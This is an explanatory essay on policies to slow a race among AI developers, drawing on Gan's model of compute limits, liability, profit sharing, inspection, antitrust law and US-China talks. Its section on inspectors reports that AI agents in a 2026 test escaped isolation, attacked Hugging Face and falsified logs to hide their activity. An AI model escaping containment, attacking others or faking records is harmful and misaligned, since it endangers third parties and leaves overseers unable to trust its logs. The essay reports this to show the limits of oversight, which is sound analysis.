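A more basic assumption is that AI becomes safer with time. If safety knowledge didn't accumulate, slowing down would only prolong exposure to dangerous systems, and in Gan's model neither racing companies nor a common rule would slow development. Someone who thinks safety researchers can learn little until more advanced systems exist should expect much less benefit from any delay.

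The common rule in the table is also extreme, because companies spend almost nothing on capability research for nearly six years. The model leaves out the value of medicines and other benefits that arrive late. If the rule may delay the finish by at most 12 months, the best one lowers the chance of catastrophe only to 47%.

### One careful company, open research and voluntary audits

If only one of the three companies adopts the common rule's research share, its rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what the same limit achieves when it binds all three. By Gan's formula, the careful company's chance of winning the prize drops from a third to about 1%.

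When one company drops back, its rivals might not slow down. They are left in a closer contest with each other, which makes speed more useful. But each can also expect to earn more, so it has more to lose in a catastrophe. Which effect is larger depends on the size of the prize. With Gan's numbers, the two effects cancel exactly if the company holds back a little, and the rivals slow down only if it holds back a lot.

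Open research does far better in the model. If every company publishes its discoveries immediately, they all work from the same knowledge and none can get ahead. A company that works harder then brings the finish forward for everyone. Its effort saves a third as much time as it would in a private race but adds just as much danger. Each company therefore faces the same trade-off between time and danger as under a common rule, and average research effort falls to the same 0.06%.

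This result holds only if companies publish all their discoveries immediately. A company that publishes three months late has a three-month head start, and a company that keeps its best discovery secret can win the race. Gan's model also leaves out foreign rivals, who could read the publications, and criminals, who could use them to build tools for attacking software.

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, committing themselves to internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. The accord is voluntary and sets no limit on speed, so Gan expects it not to slow the race. It could still make the race safer by leading companies to do more safety research. If each company devotes 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 53.6%. With the same 25% share under a common rule, the chance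 is 4.1%.

The companies respond to the accord by racing harder, which makes the improvement smaller. States do the same in Stafford and colleagues' model when technology becomes safer. Gan's companies raise the share of computing power they use for research from 50% to 75%, which leaves none for customers. They can do this only because the model gives them no revenue from customers before the race ends. A real company could hardly switch off the products that earn its revenue, so the accord might reduce the danger by more than Gan calculates. He also doesn't model how well the auditors work.

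### Sharing the gains

Companies would have less reason to hurry if the winner had to share the prize. Suppose they agree in advance to pool half of it and divide that half equally. The total value stays the same, but the part that depends on winning falls from a half of the industry's value to a quarter. In Gan's model, companies then spend 8.4% of their computing power on capability research, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 49%. (Gan includes this case as a check on his assumptions, not as a study of profit sharing.)

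Sharing also saves money in the Tullock contest. If North and South agree to split half of their $36 billion prize equally, they compete for only the other $18 billion, and each spends $4.5 billion instead of $9 billion. Each nets $13.5 billion on average, up from $9 billion.

An agreement to share the gains from AI may fail when payment is due, because the winner would control AI that surpasses human scientists in every field and could be powerful enough to ignore the contract. Powell describes the same commitment problem between states. Rivals who foresee it will race as though there were no agreement. Sharing is easier to enforce if payments begin early, while courts can still protect them. For instance, each company could hold shares in the others, as Google does in Anthropic.

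Control is harder to divide than profit. A government might accept half the income from superintelligence but not a rival controlling it. An equal split among companies also gives nothing to the public, who bear part of the danger, and it could attract new companies that join the race mainly to collect a share.

### Liability

Liability makes a company pay for harm to others. In the third row of Gan's table, each company counts all the danger its own research creates for the industry, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 33%. Perfect liability between the companies would have roughly this effect. The companies in Gan's model still ignore harm to anyone outside the industry, so liability to the public could slow them further.

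Liability and profit sharing might work well together because the two incentives to race multiply each other. If companies pooled half of the prize and also counted all the danger they created, the threshold for V would be 0.25% + 1.25% = 1.5%. This is between the thresholds in the second and third rows of the table, so the chance of catastrophe would be between 12% and 33%.

However, a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $500 billion has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that costs $10 trillion. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the company's own expected loss is only $5 billion, so it would refuse to spend $6 billion on a precaution that removed the whole danger. If a disaster ended civilisation, no court would be left to hold the company liable.

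A government could instead charge companies for the danger before anything goes wrong, through a fee or compulsory insurance. It would have to put a price on a kind of disaster that has never happened. The estimates Gan mentions range from 5% to 75%. They refer to different scenarios, but a fee based on the highest would be fifteen times one based on the lowest. Perhaps only the biggest companies could afford a large fee. Liability probably works best for accidents that are serious but survivable, such as a cyberattack by an escaped AI agent, because courts can measure the damage and the company can pay for it.

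### Limits on computing power

A common rule could limit how much of its computing power each company uses for capability research. Racing companies want to use half, so if the limit were below half, they would all use as much as it allowed. The table combines Gan's results with his formula for the finishing date.

| Most that each company may spend on capability research | Months to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
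|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18 | 75% |
| 25% | 22 | 66% |
| 10% | 28 | 52% |
| 5% | 33 | 40% |

Mild limits on computing power for research do little to slow progress. In Gan's model, halving that computing power slows progress by only 29%, and total computing power keeps doubling every six months, which makes up some of the lost time.

A government might find it easier to count chips than to check what they are doing, and so limit each company's total. If companies could never install more chips than they had at the start, and still used half of them for capability research, Gan's equations imply that they would finish in about 32 months. That is almost as long as under the 5% limit, but the chance of catastrophe would be about 63% instead of 40%. The risk is lower under the 5% limit because most of the delay comes early, while the systems are fairly safe. Companies then pass through the more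 dangerous second half of the capability scale in about four months, with more safety knowledge. With a fixed number of chips, the second half takes almost eight months.

The timing of rules also matters if a foreign competitor keeps racing. Gan shows in *Agreements Have a Clock* that some domestic rules, such as a monthly ceiling on risk, make the leading country's own AI safer but increase the danger to the world. They slow the leader late in the race, when the follower can catch up and build very capable systems of its own. Care is also needed because Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that scarcer resources can make a two-company race more dangerous.

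Any limit on chips has to be divided among companies. If regulators base each company's allowance on what it already owns, the limit protects today's leaders from newcomers. Equal allowances would be fairer to small companies but would give large ones a reason to split into several. Companies will also find better algorithms that let them make more progress with the chips they are allowed, so regulators would have to keep lowering the limit.

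### Fewer developers

In Gan's model, two racing companies spend 11% of their computing power on capability research and have a 53% chance of catastrophe. With four or five companies, the share spent on capability research rises to 95% and the chance of catastrophe to 81%. A company with more rivals can take the prize from more competitors and bears a smaller share of the harm it adds. A single company would behave exactly as the common rule requires, because it would have no rivals to beat and would lose its whole business in a catastrophe.

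Both Gan and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a race with fewer developers is safer. Gan holds each company's resources fixed as the number of companies changes, whereas Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed total among them. Gan's result is less certain if each company adds a fixed amount of danger of its own, because companies may then race less hard as more join. In the cases he calculates, from one company to five, the total danger still rises with the number of companies.

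Having a single developer would avoid the race, but it would give one organisation everything that developers now compete for. That organisation would own a system more capable than any human expert, with no competitor to offer an alternative or expose its mistakes. Katzke and Futerman warn that whoever controls superintelligence might be able to end democracy, and this danger is greater if only one organisation has it. A public project would not remove the danger, because governments can abuse power too. Customers would also lose the competition that has sharply cut prices.

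Limiting the number of developers could even speed up the race for a while. If companies expected a government to license only the two best, each would have a strong reason to be among them when it chose. The winners would be today's leaders, so their support for licensing is weak evidence that it would make anyone safer.

### What inspectors would have to detect

A rule that applies to every company keeps them level, so any one of them can still gain by secretly speeding up. To enforce a limit on research, an inspector has to know how many chips a company uses, including rented ones, and what it does with them. The use is harder to check than the number. Companies use the same chips to serve customers and to train models, so a chip count or an electricity bill doesn't show how much capability research a company is doing.

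Fudenberg and Koh also suggest putting evaluators inside the company, where they could see more. In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for AI companies to slow capability development until safety research catches up. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, the first step he proposes is to give outside evaluators much the same access as employees. They would check that staff follow safety procedures and report incidents as they happen. Amodei compares them to the government supervisors who work inside large banks. Anthropic has committed to this step without waiting for others.

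Evaluators would still depend on records that the company or its AI systems produce. In July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents escaped the isolated environment where the company was testing them, and hundreds attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mentions that the agents tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. If a developer can lose track of its own systems during a test, an outside evaluator can't assume that the logs are complete.

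States would have to look for both misused chips and data centres that a rival never declared. Gan describes Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China would each declare their computing power. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, all training would take place in audited facilities, and researchers would work in the open. The two countries would pause development in 2035 and restart in 2040.

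Gan calculates how much monitoring such a pause would need, but doesn't assess whether any particular inspection method would work. In his example, countries stop finding the monitoring worthwhile once a secret project could catch up in less than about 6.9 months. The pause reaches that point after 18.9 months because both sides keep installing chips. If both sides also do the same amount of safety research and can verify it, the agreement lasts 25.5 months, less than half of Plan A's five years.

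Gan's cost of monitoring includes money and staff but not the risk of exposing secrets. Inspectors who learn enough about a data centre to confirm that it is obeying a treaty may also learn how to copy its research or sabotage it. Gan cites Coe and Vaynman, who argue that this risk is why arms control agreements are rare.

Current verification methods work best for large, declared facilities. They are least able to monitor small or secret facilities, identify the purpose of a computation, or detect discoveries that make existing chips more productive. An agreement that can tolerate small violations is therefore more realistic than one that a single hidden project could overturn.

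### When an agreement to slow down breaks the law

At the Asilomar conference, biologists voluntarily agreed to pause gene-editing research until they had safety practices in place (Fountain, 2026, *What the AI race can learn from a historic pause*). But AI companies compete for much more money, and American law restricts what they may agree with one another.

The Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as fixing prices or limiting output with no other purpose, as illegal in themselves. Holland & Knight warns that a safety argument is unlikely to save such an agreement. Courts judge other agreements by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. If several AI companies agreed to slow down, a court might treat the agreement as a limit on output. The companies would face less legal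 risk if they invested jointly in safety research and each chose its own pace, but they would still have an incentive to race.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which covers joint research, gives companies only partial protection from antitrust law. Amodei's second step, in which companies in democratic countries agree on limits to development, may therefore need government mediation or an antitrust waiver. His evaluators don't need a waiver because each company can invite them in on its own.

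Courts have good reason to be suspicious of such agreements. Gan's common rule maximises the companies' joint payoff, which is also a cartel's goal. Companies following it might slow down too much, because it leaves out the benefits customers lose by waiting, or too little, because it also leaves out the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else. A judge would have to decide which omission matters more. Companies could also use safety meetings to agree on prices. Gan suggests treating agreements on research speed and safety standards separately from agreements on prices or output, but concedes that his model doesn't show that an exemption would be harmless.

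If a legislature set the limit instead, the companies wouldn't need an agreement with one another. The rule would also cover a company that refused to sign one, but it wouldn't apply in other countries.

### The talks between the United States and China

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but they have not agreed to limit the speed of development. In September 2026 they announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The next exchange was due in November. Before leaving for that month's summit in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

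Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of what these would be or when the governments would negotiate them.

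Bessent also described a more specific understanding, that a human should always take part in a decision to launch a major military operation. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that this does not appear in any of the written statements released after the talks. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Compliance would be very hard to verify because, from abroad, a commander who approves every AI recommendation within a second looks much the same as one who thinks about each.

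The incident channel is a smaller but more practical step. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then need a shared threshold for notifying each other, and technical staff to run the channel. The channel could stop one side from mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack. But neither government would report its own secret research projects, so the channel would do little to make a pause enforceable.

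The competition for chips has intensified. Three days before the summit, the American government restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in other countries. Bessent said afterwards that American companies must keep their lead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In Gan's model, slowing the follower's research gives the leader more time to respond to cheating, so such restrictions could make a later agreement easier to monitor. They also give China reason to doubt that the United States wants an agreement, and to build its own chips, which nobody else can count. Bessent said China was already ordering few of the American chips it may still buy as it tries to develop its own industry. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.
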